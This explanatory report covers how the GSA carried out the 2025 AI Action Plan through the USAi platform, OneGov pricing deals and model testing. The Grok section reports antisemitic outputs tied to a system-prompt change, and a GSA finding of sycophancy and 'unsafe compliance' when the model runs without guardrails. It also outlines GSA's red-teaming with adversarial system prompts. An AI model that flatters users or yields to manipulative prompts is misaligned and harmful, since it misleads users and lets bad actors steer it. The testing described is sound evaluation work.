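# America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the tasks it gave the General Services Administration

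## What the Action Plan asked the General Services Administration to do

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, sets out the Trump administration's aims for AI across the federal government, from data-centre permits to export controls. Two of its recommendations, four sentences in total, concern the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that negotiates contracts and runs shared services for the rest of the government. The plan recommends that GSA manage an "AI procurement toolbox" through which any agency could choose an AI model, and that a new program with GSA help agencies transfer AI capabilities to one another. GSA has since presented two of its projects as carrying out the plan: USAi, a shared platform for trying AI models, and OneGov, a strategy of negotiating with suppliers on behalf of the whole government.

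### How an agency buys software

Each federal agency has its own contracting officers, who mostly buy under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Staff first determine what the agency needs and what the market offers. If a government-wide contract already covers a suitable product, the contracting officer can place an order under it. They usually look in GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of approved vendors, products and prices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that Schedule vendors hold contracts with GSA that leave the quantity and timing of purchases open, so an agency can order without negotiating from scratch. An agency with a recurring need can also use a blanket purchase agreement, which sets out prices and conditions for future orders.

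When no existing contract fits, the agency writes a new one. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an award under the ordinary rules can take two years. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft local plans for reducing disaster risk, and used an existing contract because a new one would have missed their deadlines. But that contract did not let them require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award. With either kind of contract, an agency official must also authorise the system before the agency uses it.

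The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets budget and management rules for agencies, writes policy on how agencies use and buy AI. The administration was already moving federal purchases towards GSA when the plan gave the agency its AI tasks. President Trump had signed orders in March and April 2025 telling agencies to take steps to consolidate procurement there, and OMB followed with a directive in July.

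### What kind of document the plan is

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, and it called for an action plan within 180 days, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan has three "pillars" (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) and lists "recommended policy actions" under each policy heading. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Covington & Burling, counted 103 of these actions in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*. The White House spoke of more than 90.

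A recommended policy action has no legal force of its own. The plan's objective, according to an introduction that carries the names of presidential advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described the contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). In *Trump's Plan for AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called the key items "proposals" and noted that they rely on tools the federal government already has. An agency head can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, though the White House can still apply pressure. To bind agencies, the administration needs another instrument, such as an executive order or an OMB memorandum.

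Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released, covering ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None of them is about the toolbox or the capability-sharing program. The order on bias gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance and agencies a further 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The two GSA items have no deadline or funding. Kratsios told reporters on a press call that all the plan's actions could be done in six months to a year, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete* (2025). That would mean some time between late January and late July 2026, but the plan itself contains no such date.

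### The six actions on adoption in government

Both GSA items are on page 11 of the plan, in the section "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government", which begins on page 10. GSA appears nowhere else in the plan, including its last pages, which cover export controls, national-security testing of the most advanced models, and biosecurity.

The section's first recommendation is to make the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council the main venue for coordination between agencies on adopting AI. The second is a talent exchange, so that an agency short of data scientists or software engineers could borrow them from another. The toolbox and the capability-sharing program are next, followed by a mandate to give staff access to frontier language models (the most capable ones) and training in how to use them. Finally, OMB would bring together agencies that deal heavily with the public to try AI in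 their services.

The plan describes the Advanced Technology Transfer and Capability Sharing Program in a single sentence. The program's purpose is to "quickly transfer advanced AI capabilities and use cases between agencies". GSA's role is less clear than in the toolbox, because the White House wanted the program set up "with GSA" without naming a lead agency.

It is also unclear what agencies would share with one another. A "capability" might be a piece of code, an adapted model, a licence that a second agency can join, or only a written account of what worked. Some of these are much harder to share than others, partly because of contracts. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the outputs of a damage-assessment model with federal and state partners, because FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. The program would face this problem early if it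 shared working systems rather than written accounts, which mostly avoid it. A fair minimum test is whether the program exists, under this name or another, and has given at least one agency a usable AI capability from another.

### The toolbox, part by part

The toolbox item is longer, and it splits into six parts that an outsider can check.

| Part of the toolbox | What would meet it | What the wording leaves open |
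|---|---|---|
| GSA manages it, in coordination with OMB | GSA runs the system and OMB has a working role | Whether OMB approves decisions or only advises |
| Uniformity across government "to the greatest extent practicable" | Agencies share the same terms, prices or procedures | Which of these must be uniform, and who judges what is practicable |
| Any agency can easily choose among multiple models | Agencies large and small can reach several models without a long procedure | Whether choosing means testing, buying or both; whether several models from one developer would do |
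| Compliance with relevant privacy, data governance and transparency laws | An agency that picks a model this way stays within those laws | Which laws are relevant, and whether GSA or the agency does the checking |
| Freedom to customise models | Agencies can adapt a model to their own work | Whether this means adding instructions and documents, or retraining the model |
| A catalogue of other agencies' AI uses | Staff can look up what other agencies do with AI | Whether the catalogue has to sit inside the same system |

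The verb "choose" could mean only comparing models and picking one, in which case a good test site is enough. It could also mean picking a model and putting it to daily use, which requires a contract, a price and an authorisation. GSA would then also have to offer a way to buy. This broader reading better fits the word "procurement" in the toolbox's name, although the item contains nothing about orders or payment. Lee and colleagues did not separate the two meanings in September 2025. They wrote that agencies procuring an AI product could choose from standard models in the toolbox, and in the same passage they pointed to USAi, which they described as a way to test models.

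The phrase "any Federal agency" is also awkward. The plan has a separate section on the Department of Defense, on the grounds that its operational needs are unique, and OMB's rules on buying AI exempt the intelligence agencies. A toolbox for civilian agencies alone would be sensible, but it would not meet the plan's literal wording.

FEMA's experience with its ready-made contract suggests that uniformity and customisation work against each other. If every agency orders on identical terms, GSA can negotiate and check once for everybody, but an agency with unusual needs may be unable to add its own conditions. The plan calls for uniformity as far as practicable and "ample flexibility" for agencies, but it has no rule for cases where the two conflict. GSA could keep the contract standard and let agencies vary how they set up the model, though the item doesn't require this.

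The item lists privacy, data governance and transparency laws, but not security laws. It also does not mention FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Agencies need a security authorisation regardless, so GSA could build a system that matched the list exactly and still left every agency to do its own security review. That would make the word "easily" hard to defend.

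The catalogue looks like the simplest part because agencies already publish lists of their AI uses, which OMB combines in its AI Use Case Inventory. The inventory is a rough guide for buyers, though. GAO's auditors used these lists to find AI purchases to study, but they had to ask agency officials whether the entries involved contracts.

On the day of the plan's release, FedScoop reported that GSA already ran an internal platform, GSAi, which gave its staff a choice of models. It also reported that GSA was looking into connecting the tool with technology at other agencies.

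### Two recommendations that raise the stakes

The mandate on staff access does not mention GSA, but it affects how large the toolbox would have to be. The White House wanted agencies to provide frontier language models, along with training, to everyone on their staff whose work "could benefit", as far as practicable. If agencies followed this literally, the toolbox would have to serve much of the federal workforce rather than just specialists, and the price per user would matter much more. The plan does not specify how many employees should get access, how to decide whose work "could benefit", or who would issue the mandate. An agency could therefore justify giving accounts to a few hundred analysts or to nearly everyone with a computer.

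The other recommendation, on page 4 in a section on free speech, would limit federal contracts to developers of frontier language models "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Read literally, the condition applies to the company, so a developer could lose its place in the toolbox altogether because of one failing model. The executive order of the same day applies instead to the models that agencies buy, which must meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It makes vendors liable for the cost of decommissioning a model that does not comply.

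This gave GSA a further task that the plan's text does not assign to it. A senior official told reporters that the White House expected GSA to write contract language holding models to "a standard of truthfulness", FedScoop reported. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the government "should not be acting as a Ministry of AI Truth". A contracting officer also needs evidence to decide that a model is neutral, and the plan has no test for neutrality. A strict test would reduce the choice of models that the toolbox is supposed to offer. GSA's AI-specific contract language came much later, with an effective date of 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

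### What GSA already owed under M-25-22

Some of GSA's duties on AI purchasing predated the plan. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum to the heads of agencies with deadlines attached.

OMB's memorandum gave GSA 100 days, until 12 July 2025, to develop a plan for releasing public guides to buying AI. The guides were to cover the legal authorities, approaches and contract vehicles available to agencies, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. OMB set no deadline for the guides themselves. GSA had 200 days from the memorandum, until 20 October 2025, to develop a web repository, open only to executive branch agencies, where buyers could share what they knew. OMB suggested that the repository might hold standard contract clauses and the prices agencies had negotiated for common AI systems. OMB wrote that agencies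 "should" contribute, which is weaker wording than it used for its firm requirements.

The memorandum also specifies some of the contract terms that the White House later wanted to make uniform. In contracts from solicitations issued 180 days or more after the memorandum, agencies must include protections against dependence on a single vendor. They must also bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

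The first of GSA's two deadlines had passed eleven days before the Action Plan appeared, and the second was three months away. The plan cited M-25-22 in a footnote, as an example of OMB cutting back Biden-era rules, but did not mention the guides or the repository. Those were reference material for contracting staff. In July the White House also asked for a working system in which an agency could choose and adapt a model, along with a catalogue of uses and a program for moving capabilities between agencies. The repository, the catalogue and the transfer program would all help agencies learn from one another, but neither M-25-22 nor the plan explains how they fit together.

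## USAi, the shared platform for trying AI models

GSA opened USAi to other agencies on 14 August 2025, 22 days after the Action Plan came out. In its announcement, GSA called USAi an "evaluation suite" where agencies could try AI models at no cost. GSA also wrote that the launch "directly supports" the plan's priorities, though most of the platform was older than the plan.

### The staff chatbot and the AI.gov code

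USAi grew out of a chatbot for GSA's own staff. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* reports that 35% of employees used the chatbot at least once in its first five weeks. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* recounts that the team learned from its prototypes that staff wanted application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model, as well as a chat window. Managers also wanted to know how their organisation was using AI.

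All of this was visible on the internet by June 2025. GSA's in-house software group, Technology Transformation Services, had put code for a website called AI.gov on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a launch date of 4 July, as 404 Media reported. PYMNTS's *Elements of White House AI Action Plan Leaked Online Revealing Some Details* (2025) listed three components: a chatbot, an "all-in-one API" for models from several companies, and a tool named CONSOLE that would show managers which models their teams preferred. USAi has the same three parts under nearly the same names. Even the slogans survived. The AI.gov draft promised to "save time while reducing operating costs", and so does the home page, USAi's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, which GSA's websites adopted in 2026.)

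Members of Congress wrote to GSA about AI.gov on 22 July, one day before the White House published the plan. The letter is on the U.S. Senate website.

PYMNTS treated the code as a leaked piece of the Action Plan, but the White House may instead have written its toolbox recommendation knowing what GSA was already building. No public document settles the matter. The clearest addition between June and August was model testing. The June description of CONSOLE, as PYMNTS quoted it, covered usage figures, while the finished Console also has evaluations to help agencies pick a model.

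In December 2025, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) tied USAi more closely to the plan. It described the chance to "test drive" models before buying as "a central pillar" of the plan, on which GSA's engineers had "delivered" quickly. Testing is not one of the plan's three pillars, and the toolbox recommendation is about choosing among models, not trying them first. A trial helps an agency choose, so USAi is a reasonable way to carry out the recommendation, although it wasn't built for that purpose.

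### Joining, and what an agency gets

The launch announcement described USAi as available at once to all federal agencies. In practice, an agency first had calls with GSA's team, saw a demonstration and signed a memorandum of understanding. GSA then set up a separate environment for the agency and worked with a contact person there to get it ready. GSA planned this as a six-month trial. By April 2026, USAi had a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

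Employees mostly use Chat, a single window where they can ask models from different companies questions, summarise documents or draft code. The API is for automated work, such as processing large sets of records. GSA uses it to draft procurement documents and find errors in administrative data, according to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025). Zach Whitman is GSA's chief AI officer and the main public voice of USAi.

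Managers and technical staff use the Console to decide who may use which model, run standard tests, compare answers side by side and export the results for an audit. They can also write their own tests, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). The Console tracks how many tokens each model uses. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies count to charge for use. Whitman told FedTech that there is "a crossover point" at which a flat fee per employee becomes cheaper than paying by the token. An agency has little idea where that point lies until its staff have used the tools for a while, which may be the most practical reason to run a trial.

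Agencies can add their own restrictions or rely on the model developer's, and they can build software around the API. This counts as customising a model in a lighter sense of the plan's phrase, without retraining it.

The range of models has varied. FedScoop reported at the launch that USAi offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GSA's budget request of April 2026 listed those four along with Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. USAi's home page now says the API connects to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A choice between developers is the part of the toolbox recommendation that USAi fulfils most clearly, since even the shortest of these lists includes three.

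Whitman said that whatever an agency puts into the tools is "completely private" to that agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, while GSA works with data on which agencies are adopting AI, for what uses, with how many users and to what effect. But the platform has to take in much more than usage data. Its privacy notice covers the content of uploaded documents, web searches that Chat generates from a prompt, ratings, location, and the models a user requests. Whitman's assurance therefore depends on GSA keeping its own analysts away from material that its system holds.

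### Security approval and the fast track for AI products

An agency's own authorisation of a system is called an "authority to operate". The responsible official can rely on a FedRAMP assessment but must still sign the authorisation.

GSA did not need a new security assessment for every model, because it reached them through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, cloud services it already had under contract. "Not every agency does," Whitman said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. Whitman's strategy document calls USAi itself a "FedRAMP-authorized environment", whereas the home page says only that GSA works with providers that meet FedRAMP standards. Authorisation of the underlying cloud would not by itself cover the software GSA wrote on top of it, and GSA's team prepared separate paperwork for an authority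 to operate.

Some people liked USAi because it might get around slow approvals. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the Defense Department, did not find it "super novel", but complained that agencies' chief information officers were "dragging their feet" on authorising commercial chatbots. If USAi could bypass them, he said in GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*, "I think that's good." The idea was optimistic, because someone at each agency still has to sign the memorandum and agree to let staff in.

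GSA also credited the Action Plan with a change at FedRAMP, which GSA runs. Under an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, a company selling an AI cloud service no longer needs a federal agency to sponsor it to enter the approval process, and automated checks are supposed to make that process cheaper. Within 20x, FedRAMP prioritises conversational AI products meant for routine use by federal workers. In December 2025, GSA expected to complete the first three of these authorisations in January 2026. They were at the "Low" level, for systems in which a breach would do limited damage, so they would not have allowed much sensitive work.

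The plan's actions on government adoption do not cover security authorisation, so the priority track is GSA's own useful contribution to the general aim of those actions.

### Testing models, and the case of Grok

GSA decides which models enter USAi. By August 2025 it had a new AI safety team and a procedure for approving "families" of models, meaning successive versions from one developer. The team measures the models' performance and red-teams them, which means attacking them to see whether they produce harmful output.

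Much of the method depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. Whitman described three rounds, in which testers run a model with no system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion", then with an ordinary prompt, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to provoke bad behaviour. A safety board uses the results to judge whether the model family meets its standards.

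Grok, xAI's chatbot, was an obvious candidate for this kind of testing because it had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers on X in July 2025. Someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. GSA's team tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for its cause and tested for systematic bias. It passed the results to the office of the chief data officer, which concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Whitman, the chief AI officer in charge of USAi, was also chief data officer and so headed the office that cleared the model. In September GSA agreed to sell Grok to agencies at a nominal price but did not put it on USAi, so agencies could not try it there before buying.

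On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) gave a much less favourable account of the testing. The newspaper's sources said a GSA team had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The report found that the failures were not confined to rare cases and showed a "tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added protections Grok was too ready to do what it was told. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* summarised the same reporting, saying that GSA saw the model as sycophantic and easy to manipulate and that the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

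The Journal also reported that GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on USAi. The logo was added, but Grok itself was kept off the platform, largely because of the safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency evaluates all frontier models rigorously and had "followed established procedures" in this case. He did not address the findings. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had already asked OMB to bar Grok from federal systems, accused the administration of favouring Musk over independent testing.

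GSA's two verdicts may be consistent. The September approval was for use within the safety team's guidelines, while the later criticism was of Grok without guardrails, and a model can behave well under a careful system prompt and badly without one. Unguarded behaviour still matters on USAi because agencies can connect their own software and write their own instructions. Neither account included test scores. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but it quoted the internal report directly, and Grok's absence from the platform fits what the sources said.

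Five weeks later, GSA's budget request listed xAI among the companies whose models USAi offered. Grok may have passed another review by then, or GSA may have listed xAI before its models were available, as had happened with the logo.

Testing is meant to continue after a model is approved. The official who spoke to FedScoop in September said that GSA was "continuously monitoring" Grok and running safety benchmarks. The Console also lets agencies repeat standard tests on the models they use.

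### Help from CAISI

In his September 2025 strategy, Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GSA later announced a partnership with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's specialist body for testing AI models. CAISI was to supply testing tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and take part in trials in real federal work. The two agencies also promised evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use.

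The checklists could also be valuable to agencies that buy directly from a vendor, since they too have to judge models. But CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired and dismissed the first within days in April, and the second resigned after a few months. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put its budget at $10 million a year.

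GSA can still receive tools and advice from CAISI privately, and the two could circulate checklists within government. But because CAISI has stopped publishing, it is poorly placed to help the public judge how GSA tests its models.

### The promised report and the number of users

In February 2026 Whitman said that GSA would publish a report on USAi's first six months. He told Nextgov/FCW that "we owe the public some transparency" about whether the platform was succeeding. He was also forming a board of representatives from participating agencies and wanted a steering committee in place before what he called a "State of the Union of the USAi".

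Nextgov/FCW reported that the Action Plan had mandated this work, which could mean either the results or the whole program. Neither reading matches the plan, which is not binding and does not mention such a report in its section on government adoption. Whitman gave a better reason, that the public is owed an account. The report has received little attention since. The two news stories on USAi's new charges in September 2026, by FedScoop and the trade publication MeriTalk, did not mention it.

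Such a report would help, because the public adoption figures are few and hard to compare. Whitman told FedTech in December 2025 that GSA had rolled the platform out to more than 20 agencies. The April budget request put the number using it at 15. Some agencies may have left, or the larger figure may include agencies that had signed up but not started using it. Whitman had said it was "too early to tell" what the effects were, partly because a 43-day government shutdown had interrupted the trial.

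The number of agencies is also a poor guide to the number of people using USAi. An agency can join with a handful of testers or with its whole workforce, and the plan's recommendation on access covered all employees whose work could benefit. In May 2026 Whitman told MeriTalk (2026) that usage data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users. He said "fundamentally, we don't know" about the return from giving everybody a chatbot. The testimonials GSA has published are more enthusiastic. One small agency wrote that it could not have had such capabilities without USAi.

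### From free trial to paid service

GSA's view of USAi's purpose has shifted since the launch. In August 2025 Whitman called it an "immediate term" product with some "drawbacks" and did not expect agencies to rely on it long term, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025). By December he was saying GSA had designed it for "operational and production settings". In February he said 2027 might be "where we officially launch this thing".

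USAi had been drawing on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which combines appropriations from Congress with payments from other agencies. In the April budget request, GSA announced that it would recover the platform's costs from its users during fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that this would let GSA improve security and meet growing demand without depending only on appropriations. GSA already charges for some of its other shared services. Whitman said in May that GSA was still working out with agencies what they would pay and how large a staff the platform needed.

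On 1 September, a month before the new fiscal year, GSA updated its website to state that USAi now cost a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", as Dille (2026) reported for MeriTalk. So an agency pays GSA to run the platform and also covers what the AI companies charge for its staff's requests. GSA gave Will (2026) no details for the article *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. On 25 November, GSA's *Buy SI* page still had the same phrase and no amounts. An undated notice on USAi's *Partnerships* page states that the free trial is over and that GSA is still setting the rates.

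At a webinar in October, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, argued that USAi is worth paying for. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that he said GSA does "most of the boring work". He said agencies avoid months of procurement and security review, by the end of which a model may be out of date, and no longer each solve the same problems "over and over and over again". Palmer also said that GSA was moving from small pilots towards broader operational use.

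This makes the paid service closer to a procurement toolbox than the free one was. During the trial, an agency that liked a model was expected to buy it elsewhere. Now it can keep using the model through USAi and pay GSA for it, which fits the broader reading of "choose" in the plan's recommendation.

The price is harder to defend while nobody outside government can see it. On the same web page, GSA offers Google's Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency until February 2027, and an agency content with one company's models may see no reason to pay a platform fee as well. Whitman answered in May that many agencies can reach only one or two cloud providers, which limits their choice of models, and that USAi adds GSA's test results and a central record of use. That argument is strongest for small agencies, which are least able to build something similar themselves. A fixed fee would also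 take the largest share of their budgets, and GSA has not said publicly whether the fee depends on an agency's size.

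## OneGov agreements and the price of commercial models

An agency that wants only one company's chatbot can skip USAi and order that chatbot at a price GSA has negotiated under OneGov. GSA launched the OneGov strategy in April 2025, according to Dille, three months before the Action Plan. The first deals were for ordinary office software. That month, GSA (2025) announced that every federal agency would temporarily pay less for Workspace, Google's email and document software.

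According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, agencies had been paying different prices for identical products because each negotiated separately, often with a reseller. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates one price with the manufacturer. In Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google*, GSA's Josh Gruenbaum described this as using "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point".

Suppliers make many of the first offers. In its *End of Year OneGov Update*, GSA asks interested companies to send a short overview, a list of what they already sell to the government and a proposed discount. The very low AI prices may therefore result as much from the companies wanting federal users as from GSA's bargaining.

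### From a catalogue listing to an order

On 5 August 2025, 13 days after the plan's release, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies can buy products listed there without spending months negotiating their own contract terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

The special prices came separately, through OneGov agreements. These offer discounts, usually for a limited time, on products that agencies can mostly order through the schedule. Resellers handle many of these offers. Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, for example, directs agencies that want the Gemini package to a schedule contract.

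An agency buys nothing under OneGov until it places an order. GSA tells buyers that the normal ordering rules still apply, so a contracting officer has to get quotes and document the choice, in addition to the usual security authorisation. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products under OneGov by May 2026, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people. That figure counts people with access, many of whom may never have opened the tools.

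GSA linked each step to the plan. It wrote that the schedule additions and the Anthropic agreement "directly" supported the plan, and Gruenbaum said of the Google deal that GSA was "delivering on" the plan. GSA did not mention the AI procurement toolbox in any of these announcements. The low prices fit the plan's recommendation on staff access better than its recommendation for the toolbox, because an agency could give all its staff a chatbot for a few dollars. They also helped agencies choose between models, since an agency could afford to order two or three and compare them.

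### The first prices and what replaced them

OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in August 2025 to charge $1 per agency. Anthropic offered up to a year of Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and extended the offer to Congress and the courts, according to GSA's release of 12 August. Google undercut both on 21 August with Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency. The price included search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, and software for employees to build their own AI agents, according to GSA's announcement.

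The table combines these terms with GSA's OneGov portal and its price list of 25 November 2026.

| Product | First OneGov price | End of the offer | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per agency, later $1 per user | 30 September 2026, extended to 31 October | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
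| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026, extended to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 | $0.47 per agency |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 14 March 2027 | $0.42 per agency |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 | $0.25 per agency |

At some point Anthropic's price changed from $1 per agency to $1 per user, and the portal lists no reason for the change. For a department with 50,000 users, the bill would rise from $1 to $50,000, which is still very little for commercial software.

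Reports differ on when Google's offer was due to end. GSA announced it as "valid through 2026", and Fox Business repeated the phrase, which sounds like the end of December. But GSA's portal and the reseller's guide, Carahsoft's *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, both gave 30 September 2026. That is the last day of the government's 2026 fiscal year, so GSA probably meant the fiscal year in its announcement.

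The offer continued past that date. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google extended it in September and let it expire on Sunday 15 November, and that GSA's website showed a new end date by the following Tuesday. Agencies can therefore still order Gemini at the original price. Carahsoft described that price as covering one year, so an agency that orders late may keep it well beyond February.

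OpenAI was the first company to move to a new kind of agreement, under which agencies pay for the tokens they use. GSA announced the 27-month deal, starting on 1 October, on 10 September 2026. Agencies pay half the usual price for tokens, with no platform fee or minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that the first deals had let agencies try the technology before a lengthy acquisition, and called paying by use "the next logical step".

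Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, as reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). On 27 October it agreed to a 40% discount, also without a minimum. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes this discount as the company's first to apply however agencies buy Claude. It was to extend to purchases through cloud providers within months.

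Google has announced nothing similar. Customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends, according to a Carahsoft page reported by FedScoop. Until then, Google is nearly free while its two main rivals charge for every request, so it could win some of their users.

### The cost for an agency of 1,000 people

Under the first agreement, an agency that gave ChatGPT to 1,000 employees would have paid $1 for the year. Under the new one, OpenAI waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). The waiver would be worth $180,000 a year to this agency, but it would now have to pay for tokens.

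GSA's price list gives the discount but not the price per token, so the costs here assume that each employee uses tokens with a list price of $10 a month. The agency's annual usage would then come to $120,000 at list price, and it would pay OpenAI $60,000. The same usage of Claude would cost $72,000, up from $1,000 at a dollar per user, while Gemini would still cost 47 cents.

A few heavy users can raise these sums sharply. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 employees start running coding agents and each use $500 worth of tokens a month. The ChatGPT bill rises from $60,000 to $207,000, and those 50 account for nearly three-quarters of it. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, on this "budgeting challenge". Gartner, another research firm, added that vendors are not open about how they count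 and bill tokens. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly.

Where most employees rarely open the chatbot, though, paying by use is cheaper than a licence for each of them.

### How large the savings are

GSA's main argument for OneGov is bargaining power. Stanton said at a webinar in August 2026 that when agencies buy separately, they duplicate work, accept different terms and lose leverage. She put the savings so far at $1.6 billion. A month earlier, GSA's deputy administrator had estimated them at $1.2 billion, according to Edwards (2026), in *Mike Lynch*. By 10 September the figure was $1.68 billion, of which GSA attributed about $1.4 billion, or 83%, to AI agreements.

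GSA did not explain the calculation in its September release, but it wrote that the AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out at $400 each. That is more than twice the $180 annual licence fee that OpenAI is now waiving. GSA may have used higher list prices, included the value of the tokens, or counted each employee once per product.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these details. If GSA multiplied list prices by the number of people with access, it counted many licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. An agency that takes 10,000 such licences for $1 has gained something useful, but it has not cut its spending by $1.8 million. A discount on software that an agency was already buying, such as Workspace, does reduce its spending. GSA says it uses spending data and past prices to assess OneGov offers, so it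 should be able to report discounts on existing purchases separately from discounts on new ones.

Anthropic's estimate that the discounts in its new agreement will save the government $1 billion has a similar problem, because it depends on a sales forecast. At 40% off, saving that much would require usage worth $2.5 billion at list price, for which federal, state and local buyers would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion.

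### Whether cheap offers create dependence

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the main objection to nominal pricing in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop quoted her argument that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk, while the real costs "arrive later", after employees have built their routines around one product. Tillipman did not expect agencies to be technically locked in, but thought that most people would stay with a tool because switching is "such a pain". She also noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against suppliers that price below cost to win a first contract.

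In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compared the AI offers with the free security upgrades that Microsoft gave agencies after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s. Agencies became tied to the upgraded products and later had to pay for them.

GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in because agencies can still choose the products that suit them, and suppliers compete both for OneGov agreements and for individual orders. That accurately describes the rules, but Tillipman's concern is that agencies may get used to a product and find switching too disruptive, even when they are free to do it.

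The renewals give mixed evidence on Tillipman's warning that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to large discounts for more than two years, with no minimum spend, and Google kept its nominal price. This suggests that companies were still competing for federal users. But agencies went from a fixed price of almost nothing to an open-ended bill, and a percentage off the list price is hard to judge without knowing what other large customers pay. GSA would have been in a stronger position if it had fixed the renewal price in August 2025, before anyone relied on the tools.

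In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected companies to justify their new prices with data on usage and costs. None did so publicly, though some may have done so privately.

The offers are also hard on smaller competitors, which can rarely afford to give a product away for a year. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, 18 months after the strategy began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The company, from Maryland, has no connection with GSA's USAi. GSA replies that it will hold large manufacturers accountable for giving small firms meaningful subcontracting work. This would help a small company that installs software, but not one trying to sell a rival to ChatGPT.

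### Anthropic's removal and return

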